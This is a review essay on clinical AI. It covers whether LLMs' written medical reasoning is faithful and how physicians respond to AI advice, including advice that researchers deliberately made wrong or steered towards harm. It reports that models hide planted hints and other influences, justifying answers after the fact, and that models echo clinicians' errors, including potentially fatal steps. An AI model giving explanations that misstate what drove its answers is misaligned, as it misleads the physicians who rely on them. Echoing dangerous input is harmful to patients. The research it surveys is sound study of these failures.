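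In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in prose. They covered each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn to see which affected the answer, then compared the results with the model's attention map. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second set of X-rays, it was about +0.06. The maps were therefore almost useless for identifying which regions affected the answer.

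As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose maps matched radiologists' outlines better than chance. The contrast with the vision-language models is limited, however, because about 21% of one classifier's highlighting fell inside the outlines, roughly the same as for the best vision-language model.

### The reasoning text of an LLM

LLMs can write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical LLMs, notes that few studies have examined how these models reason. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) still calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate these models, because a model's written argument may be correct and complete but have played no part in producing the answer. It cites a 2025 study by Arcuschin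 and colleagues, which found that models justified answers after the fact even on ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely.

One way to test a medical model's explanation is to delete the parts of the question it cites and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question on which each step relied. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test with six models and 150 questions, in which removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

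These figures look worse than they are. If five findings all point to the same diagnosis, a good physician would make that diagnosis without any one of them, even though all five were real reasons for it. This could also explain why cited concepts mattered less often for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. An easy question may contain more clues than a model needs, so the model answers correctly and deleting any one clue makes no difference.

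Bolla and colleagues also report that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. But when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its runs shared only 3% to 14% of their cited concepts. Much of the apparent disagreement between models may therefore come from variation in which reasons they list or how they word them.

Adding a false clue gives clearer evidence than deleting a true one, because the researchers know what changed the answer. When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. The hint almost never appeared in ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations, and it appeared in about half of Claude's. The explanations that omitted it gave medical arguments for an answer that the hint had produced.

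Models can also leave influences out of their explanations when no hint has been planted. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) examined how LLMs choose between physicians on a patient's behalf. A physician's position in the list accounted for 8.2% of the measured influence on the choice, but the models mentioned it in at most 4% of their stated reasons. Gender accounted for 3.0%, and they mentioned it in at most 0.03% of reasons.

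Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in questions to 14 LLMs, for instance by reversing a finding or altering the patient's age. For the 11 models whose reasoning text the researchers could read, neither that text nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of edits. When they changed a question about acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, one model still discussed the acute form.

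The 72.9% is hard to interpret, however, because an explanation need not mention a detail that makes no difference, and two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The models were about as accurate when the researchers corrupted their reasoning text or asked for none. This result is more informative, and it suggests that the text contributed little to the answers on these questions.

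Explanations may reveal more about how a model reached its answer when the question is harder. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) argues, without testing the claim, that a model has to write out its steps to solve a complex problem but does so on simple ones only because it has learned to. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered more on hard questions, but their study included only 23 hard questions.

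There is also evidence in favour of reasoning text. If an LLM's reasons are faithful, they should help someone predict its answer about a slightly different patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, three of them medical. Five other LLMs predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its reasons for the first. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the reasons delivered:

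(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The reasons produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. A rise from 80% to 84%, for example, would be 20% of the possible improvement. A model's own reasons also helped more than reasons written by a different model that gave the same answer, so they seem to contain information specific to the model. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

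These results are compatible with the hint experiment because an LLM's reasons can be accurate about how it would treat a different patient and still omit what decided its answer for this one. The reasons are most useful to a physician as claims to check against the chart. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which step-by-step reasons helped physicians judge an LLM's answers. But a physician cannot infer from the reasons that nothing else influenced the answer.

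### When an LLM repeats the physician's opinion

One such influence is the physician's own opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this influence using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models. Some variants differed only in how much reasoning the model did. Each variant first suggested diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. The researchers then gave it the case with a clinician's diagnoses and next steps, and instructed it to do its own analysis without copying. The share of runs in which at least three next steps matched the clinician's rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

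When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, though some of this gain may come from copying the list. When the list omitted it and proposed poor next steps, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o did so 29.8 points less often. Clinicians had rated some of the proposed steps as potentially fatal, and the models repeated an average of 32.1% of these in at least one of 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 77.8%, and one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

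The researchers had prepared these inputs for the experiment, so they also tested whether input from real clinicians had the same effect. They gave GPT-4o 92 sets of diagnoses and next steps that 28 clinicians had submitted on six test cases in an earlier study. The share of runs with at least three matching next steps rose from 12.6% to 75.2%. GPT-4o was among the most easily steered models on the published cases, so the rise would probably be smaller with models that are harder to steer.

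When GPT-4o had chosen a wrong diagnosis and the researchers argued for the right one, it switched every time. When it had chosen the right diagnosis and they argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering were much harder to correct, switching from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in about 27% of cases, but also much harder to mislead, switching from the right diagnosis to a wrong one in 6% to 7%.

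Steering matters most when a physician treats the LLM's agreement as a second opinion. She cannot tell from a single agreement whether the LLM reached its answer independently or copied hers. Suppose again that she is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the LLM on 90%, with independent errors. Both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so when they agree, they are right 97% of the time (72/74). If the LLM always copies her, they always agree and are right 80% of the time. If it copies her in half of cases and judges independently in the rest, they are right 87% of the time when they agree.

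Lopez and colleagues found ways to reduce the effect of misleading input. GPT-5 without extra reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs, but misleading input lowered this to 65.1%. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning eliminated the drop. They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps.

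If an LLM is easily steered, Lopez and colleagues recommend that physicians ask for its opinion before sharing their own, though physicians still need to form their opinion before they ask.

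## Experiments on physicians choosing treatments with AI advice

When a physician commits to a plan before she sees an AI system's advice, researchers can measure how far the advice moves her. One measure compares the change in her dose with the change the system recommended:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

A physician who plans 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 ml and settles on 150 ml scores 0.25. She would score 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

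The score does not show whether the physician was right to change her dose, because the best dose for a sepsis patient is usually unknown. Some researchers therefore have experts rate each option beforehand, and others invent recommendations so extreme that most specialists would consider them dangerous. Under both methods, physicians score better when they agree with current practice, which is a drawback when a system is meant to improve on that practice.

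### How the AI Clinician learns from past records

The AI Clinician learned which doses to suggest for sepsis through reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of decisions that leads to the best final result. Its data came from an open database of more than 60,000 intensive care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the system splits each sepsis patient's stay into four-hour blocks and groups blocks with similar readings into 750 states. For each state, it suggests doses of fluid and noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor in septic shock.

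A dose at noon affects the patient's state at four o'clock, and that state affects how well the next dose can work. Reinforcement learning accounts for this by working backwards from the final outcome. Suppose that half of the patients who received a high dose in state A moved to state B, and the other half moved to state C. With the best later treatment, 90% of patients survive from state B and 60% from state C. The system therefore estimates a 75% chance of survival after a high dose in state A. If its estimate for a low dose in state A is 70%, it recommends the high dose.

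This comparison is fair only if the patients who received high and low doses were otherwise alike. Two patients can be assigned the same state even though one has a weak heart that barely shows in his readings, and his physician may have given him less fluid for that reason. If such patients die more often, the low dose will look worse than it is.

### Doses with and without an explanation

In their 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues tested how the AI Clinician's doses influence prescribing. They showed 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each on a computer and asked for a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. The first four cases were practice. In the other 12, each doctor met all four arms of the experiment: the patient's data alone, the data with the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state, the data with the AI's doses, and the data with the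 AI's doses and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different arms, so the researchers could compare their doses with those of doctors who had seen only the data:

| Information added | Average difference in fluid | Average difference in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
| AI doses | 90 ml/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| AI doses with an explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

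These figures count differences in either direction. Intensive care doctors vary widely in what they prescribe, so two groups given no advice would probably also differ somewhat. This may be why the effect of other doctors' doses was not statistically significant, while both AI arms had a significant effect. The colleagues' doses were real ones and differed in size from the AI's, so the results don't show that doctors trust software more than their colleagues.

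The explanation had no added effect. It used a simple form of feature importance, listing the five readings in which the patient was closest to the average patient in the same state. Doctors could see why the system had grouped the patient with those others, but not why it recommended a particular dose for the group. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this explanation, but much weaker evidence against explanations in general.

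Doctors who were enthusiastic about AI followed its recommended doses no more closely than sceptics did. Doctors' doses became more alike when the AI recommended less than they would otherwise have given, but more varied when it recommended more.

The doctors found the explanations of little use, with trainees rating their usefulness at 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 5 and senior doctors at 1.97. These ratings had no relation to how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. But a doctor might rate an explanation as useful because it persuaded her to reject the recommended dose, in which case a high rating would accompany low adherence. To tell whether this accounts for the result, researchers have to observe how physicians use explanations when the advice is bad.

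### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Researchers at Imperial College London studied how physicians choose treatments with AI advice in a simulated intensive care room, where 38 physicians could examine a mannequin, read its chart and vital signs, and question a researcher who played the nurse. Each physician treated six patients, choosing doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations, four of them safe and two unsafe, with far too much or too little of a drug. The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

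The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes requests for a second opinion, which would probably also have stopped the recommendation. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion much more often than senior physicians (65% against 25%). The "nurse" also tried to talk each physician out of one decision about an unsafe dose. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted a dose they had at first stopped.

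These physicians were about 2.9 times as likely to stop an unsafe dose as a safe one. Even if every stopped safe dose counted as an error, their overrides would improve the results of a system that is right less than about 74% of the time. The threshold should be higher here, because a physician who stops a safe dose will usually give another safe one, whereas an extreme dose can kill. Stopping safe doses can still do harm, because a system that improves on current practice will sometimes recommend doses that look strange to physicians, and the physicians in this experiment might have stopped those too.

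A recommended dose may also influence physicians who reject it. The average vasopressor dose changed by 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe recommendations and by 0.01 after safe ones. The unsafe doses were much further from ordinary practice, so moving even a small part of the way towards them could produce a larger change.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 physicians looked during such a simulation. The two sets of gaze figures are nearly identical, so these 19 were probably among the 38. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. The screen showed four explanations, including feature importance and similar cases from the training data. Their eyes rested on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones.

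The paper concludes that explanations did not appear to protect physicians from unsafe advice. The physicians rejected most of the unsafe doses anyway, presumably because the doses were so extreme. But as Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment was too small to establish that physicians gave the explanations no extra attention, and the number of looks was a quarter higher (94 compared with 75).

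Physicians' ratings of the explanations were again unrelated to their behaviour, measured this time by how often they looked at each explanation. This supports the doubts about self-reports, since a physician can look closely at an explanation whether or not she follows the advice. Looking is also an imperfect measure, because she may keep looking at an explanation only because it is hard to read.

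### Poor advice in difficult cases

Many wrong recommendations are less obvious than a massive overdose. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a real model on cases where it often gave poor advice. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar four-hour periods in past records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment whose patients died least often.

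The researchers first used the records of 6,928 other patients to estimate how well this would work. Overall, the model's choices appeared better than the original physicians' choices. This advantage disappeared among patients with many abnormal readings and among patients for whom very different treatments seemed plausible. One possible reason is that when several death rates are each based on a small group, the lowest is often due to luck.

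In late 2025, the researchers gave 228 US critical care physicians written versions of difficult cases. Each physician decided on four to six cases, one of them without advice. Five experts, who had not seen the model's output, had already rated all 14 to 16 options for each case, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of three kinds of advice:

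| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did much better than they would have by always following it. They also did significantly better than those who saw which treatments to avoid. But no kind of advice led to significantly different results from having none, so the experiment does not establish that the model helped. The results do show that poor advice need not make physicians' decisions worse on average.

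The physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice. This increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, so they did not simply recognise and discard the poor recommendations. With poor advice, they more often chose a neighbouring option, such as the recommended fluid with a different vasopressor (38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% without advice). With good advice, they did so less often (21.3%, compared with 48.7%).

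Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation and suggest that an unexpected recommendation makes physicians think again about the patient. Only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder, so the evidence for that mechanism is thin. One of them felt that someone was watching and judging her decision. Still, adapting a recommendation is a form of effective control that researchers miss if they record only whether a physician followed or rejected it.

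The researchers had expected the less directive formats to leave more room for independent reasoning. But several physicians found conflicting options confusing, and many of those shown options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. Seeing options to avoid also sometimes put physicians off a good treatment. Withholding a firm recommendation therefore doesn't ensure that physicians reason better on their own.

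### Wrong antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reported more harmful results. In August 2019, the researchers asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each case as best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choices. The recommendations appeared to come from machine learning models, but the researchers had written them and made one in three wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

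Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones. Only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant. Clinicians' confidence barely changed, so they gave no sign of knowing when the advice misled them.

Explanations did not stop wrong recommendations from lowering clinicians' scores. Clinicians scored 0.262 when a wrong recommendation came with a list of features from the patient's history that supposedly led to it, and 0.298 when it came with no explanation. The significant difference was between 0.262 and the score without any advice. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that such a list protects clinicians from wrong advice, but it does not show that the list made the advice more persuasive.

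Clinicians' scores suffered far more from disregarding correct advice than from following wrong advice. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 if they had always chosen the recommended drug, almost twice the 0.356 they scored across all cases with advice. They had little way of knowing this, because the researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, which kept clinicians from learning how reliable any one model was.

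Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug in only 5% of cases, compared with 34% among those who were not at all familiar with it. Greater familiarity was also associated with higher confidence and lower accuracy. The 5% rate is surprisingly low because two-thirds of the recommendations were the experts' best choice, and clinicians should have picked some of those drugs without advice. The researchers recruited participants through social media and gave each a $20 gift card, so some may have answered carelessly.

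### Revising a decision after advice from an LLM

LLMs have changed much more since these experiments than dosing models have, so it matters which version researchers tested. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing symptoms that suggested a heart problem, then answered four multiple-choice questions on urgency, risk and treatment. At first they could consult anything except an LLM. They then saw prepared GPT-4 answers to the first two questions, questioned GPT-4 freely about the last two, and could revise each of their own answers.

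Half of the physicians saw a white man play the patient, and their accuracy rose from 47% to 65%. The other half saw a Black woman, and their accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 63% to 80%. Much of the improvement came from the first question, where the correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. At first, 12% chose this, while 62% chose a low dose of aspirin and a stress test within two or three days.

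The experiment shows that physicians will change a decision when an LLM gives them better advice. It shows less clearly how much of the gain came from the LLM, because no group of physicians reconsidered their answers without it. GPT-4 also received a written description of a subtle abnormality on the patient's electrocardiogram, an advantage over the physicians, who had to notice it for themselves. Goh and colleagues think this made little difference, since the patient's risk score would have been moderate with or without the abnormality.

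When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. On the first question, that advice would have matched the wrong answer that 62% of the physicians had already given. Physicians who improved their answers in 2023 by following ChatGPT's advice could therefore have stayed wrong a year later, with nothing on the screen to warn them that the advice had changed.

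*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a controlled trial run between November 2023 and April 2024. In the trial, 92 physicians worked through five cases based on real patients, receiving new information in stages. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 alongside the usual reference works and half to use the reference works alone. They used scoring rubrics to grade the physicians' open-ended plans, which did not have to match a single right answer. According to *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, an earlier version of the paper, experts created the rubrics through a Delphi process, in which a panel revises its judgements over several rounds until it largely agrees.

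According to Goh and colleagues' summary of the trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored significantly higher than those without it, though no higher than GPT-4 alone. Of these experiments, this trial provides the best evidence that AI advice can improve treatment decisions, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. However, a rubric may favour thorough answers, and an LLM makes it easy to add items to a plan.

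### The same result under two labels

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, isolated the effect of knowing that advice comes from an AI, which none of the experiments above does. They studied 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Danish clinics. The physicians judged written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a test result. Some physicians saw the result labeled as an AI prediction, and others saw it labeled as a dipstick test, the strip that clinics commonly use to check urine. The accuracy was the same under both labels.

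Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less when a result was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a dipstick. If a positive dipstick would raise a physician's estimate of the chance of infection from 50% to 80%, the same result from an AI would raise it only to about 68%. Some of this caution may be reasonable, as physicians have years of experience with dipsticks. But about a third largely ignored the AI. These physicians worked in clinics that used less technology, though they practised and prescribed much like their colleagues.

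Physicians who did use the AI's predictions made two mistakes in weighing them. First, they treated positive and negative results as equally informative. For example, a hypothetical test might detect 60% of infections and wrongly flag 5% of uninfected patients. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection before the test, a positive result raises it to 92%, while a negative result lowers it only to 30%. A physician who changes her estimate by the same amount in either case will misjudge at least one of the results.

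The second mistake was to count evidence twice. When physicians saw the AI prediction together with another signal that added nothing new, they treated the two as separate pieces of evidence. Huang and colleagues report that these errors led physicians to prescribe more antibiotics when they had the AI prediction. Scepticism about AI therefore didn't protect patients, because physicians who trusted a prediction too little could still misinterpret it.

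### Advice that someone has steered towards harm

Intensive care physicians stopped most of the unsafe doses in the Imperial simulation, but the reported results of a more recent experiment are much worse. Hudes describes it in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, citing a 2026 preprint on medRxiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. In the experiment, 225 physicians received AI advice with written cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain and nerve conditions. For some decisions, the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice.

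Physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the decisions the researchers had targeted, compared with 2.0% when the advice had not been steered towards harm. Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation. If the figures hold up in peer review, they are the clearest sign in the treatment experiments that physicians may fail as a safeguard. Whether physicians catch an error probably depends on how visible it is. A physician can see that a dose is ten times too high, but it is harder to fault a treatment that is right for some patients with the same condition.

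The gap of 47 percentage points between harmful and good advice would overstate the damage if good advice prevented some harmful decisions that physicians would have made by themselves. Hudes gives no figure for physicians without advice. Two physicians detected the tampering, but about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful, so the other 223 must often have chosen something other than the harmful option without suspecting tampering.

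### What written and simulated cases leave out

Several physicians in the Imperial simulation objected that they normally set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the drugs to reach it, rather than prescribe hourly doses. On a real ward, a poor recommendation might therefore do less harm than the experiments suggest, because a nurse would reduce the dose if the patient's pressure rose too far. The physician could also revise the decision after seeing how the patient responded.

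Colleagues can help physicians avoid an unsafe dose or persuade them to accept it. Many of the junior physicians wanted a senior opinion on an unsafe dose, which is usually available in a hospital but not in an online questionnaire. However, two of them accepted such a dose because a researcher playing a nurse urged them to, and a real colleague might be more persuasive than a researcher reading from a script.

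Time pressure also differs between experiments and practice. Physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment spent a median of 106 seconds on each case, with all the relevant facts on one page and no other patients waiting. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) concerns AI support for treating injured patients, where staff have to decide quickly with limited information. Physicians in that position have less chance than those in the experiment to compare a recommendation with their own assessment, though physicians on a quiet ward may have more.

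These experiments put no real patients at risk, and physicians may check advice more carefully when they are responsible for a real patient. But Jacobs and colleagues made a third of the AI recommendations wrong, and a system that errs once in fifty cases would give physicians far less practice at catching its mistakes. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how often physicians would follow harmful advice at work.

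Randomised trials of clinical AI systems on real patients are scarce. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews such trials and describes the systems' clinical impact as still uncertain, because most studies develop models instead of testing them prospectively.

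## Diagnostic experiments on whether physicians catch wrong AI advice

A diagnosis, unlike most doses, usually has a known right answer, so researchers can measure how often physicians reject an AI system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Those two rates and the system's accuracy largely determine whether physicians' overrides do more good than harm.

When the correct diagnosis is known, researchers can also estimate how many errors the AI's advice caused, but they need a comparison group of physicians who get no advice. Suppose 40 out of 100 physicians answer wrongly after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. If 30 out of 100 similar physicians answer wrongly without advice, the AI probably caused about 10 of the 40 errors.

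The error rates from such experiments do not apply directly to treatment decisions. A diagnosis usually either fits the patient's disease or doesn't, whereas a physician can move part of the way towards a recommended dose, and two different doses may both be acceptable. But diagnostic errors often lead to treatment errors. For example, a physician who mistakes heart failure for pneumonia will probably prescribe antibiotics when the patient needs a drug that removes fluid. Physicians also check both kinds of advice in a similar way, by comparing it with what they know about the patient.

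### Errors planted in an LLM's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and co-authors tested whether physicians would catch an LLM's mistakes after a course that taught them to evaluate its output. The trial's 44 participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference material. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

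Three reviewers graded the answers without knowing which advice a physician had received. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, for evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps:

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

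The 14-point loss probably understates the harm to physicians who read a wrong recommendation. If the scores average all six cases and the loss occurred only in the three altered ones, it was about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect participants who didn't consult it, those who did lost about 40 points on the altered cases.

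Assuming again that accuracy fell only in the altered cases, physicians' top diagnosis was still accurate in about 62% of them. The trial can't show whether the training contributed to this, because every participant had taken the course. It does show that 20 hours of training were not enough to prevent a substantial loss of accuracy.

### Wrong advice or wrong AI advice

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that it shows the effect of wrong information from any source. Physicians might have done just as badly if a colleague had given them the same mistaken opinion. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), both groups had access to GPT-4o, and the researchers treated a larger gap between the groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But there would be a gap even if physicians checked AI advice as carefully as any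 other advice.

A third group could settle the question by receiving the same recommendations, with the same errors, presented as the work of a senior colleague. If this group scored as badly as the AI group, the wrong information would explain the loss. If it scored better, the difference would measure how much less critical physicians are of AI than of a colleague. It might also score worse, because the Danish primary care physicians who judged possible urinary infections changed their beliefs less when the same test result carried an AI label.

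A fourth group that received no advice would show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. The trial also leaves this question open, because the physicians who received errors also received three good recommendations.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right about what the trial measured. But their objection matters less to a hospital deciding whether to introduce an LLM, because the LLM's errors will reach physicians regardless of why physicians accept them. One LLM can also repeat the same mistake to thousands of physicians, which a mistaken colleague cannot do.

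The objection matters more when choosing a remedy. If physicians trust AI too much, reminding them that it is fallible may help. If they would accept any plausible wrong opinion, that reminder will do little, and they need a way to check each recommendation.

### Whether explanations expose wrong advice

Explanations are meant to provide such a check. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested them on 457 US clinicians, who were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from one that the researchers had deliberately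 biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations:

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The explanations could still have had a useful effect, but they are unlikely to have undone all of the harm.

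The explanations failed even though they displayed the model's fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that it was unrelated to the cause of the breathing problem, and discount the prediction. A faithful explanation may therefore fail because physicians don't draw the right conclusion from it. An accompanying editorial led by Rohan Khera of Yale, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, warns that ordinary time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

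The biased predictions lowered accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard ones raised it. If both averages held in practice, AI predictions without explanations would improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about one in five were biased (2.9/14.2).

Heat maps have also added little when the AI's advice was mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The further gain from the heat map was not significant.

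Explanations in prose have produced more contradictory results. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. The physicians saw an image model's diagnosis and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images. Without AI, 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were correct. The model's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, while the prediction with GPT-4V's reasons raised it by 17.7.

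*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* summarises it as showing that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In this sample, clinicians were 8.1 points less accurate when they also saw the reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from 20.7 points less accurate to 4.4 points more accurate. The experiment doesn't support adding the reasons to improve accuracy, but it doesn't establish that they made physicians less accurate.

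Spitzer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw the list were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

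Spitzer and colleagues attribute the advantage to physicians' better ability to judge whether GPT-4 was right. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 support this only in part:

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Agreement when GPT-4 was right | Agreement when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
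| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover answers with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.)

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses much more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but no more often than with the plain answer. Its advantage over the plain answer seems to come from radiologists accepting more of the correct diagnoses and from GPT-4 making more of them, since asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%.

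The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally correct or incorrect, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, though they point out that this analysis drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference. Even so, the experiment is better evidence for prompting an LLM to reason than for showing physicians the reasoning. Researchers could test directly whether showing the reasoning helps by generating one step-by-step answer and hiding the steps from half of the physicians.

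The same figures show that radiologists need to find the correct diagnosis as well as reject the wrong one. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases. A radiologist who agreed with about 91% of those 16 correct diagnoses would get 14.6 cases right. She would also reject about 2.8 of the four wrong diagnoses, and would need to replace roughly half of those with the correct one to match GPT-4. Since GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, they must often have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

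### Task, expertise and format

The experiments' results differ on how much harm wrong advice does, as well as on explanations. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased predictions greatly reduced accuracy, but Xu and colleagues found that wrong predictions had almost no effect on the accuracy of primary care physicians. Xu and colleagues call these physicians resilient and credit their expertise.

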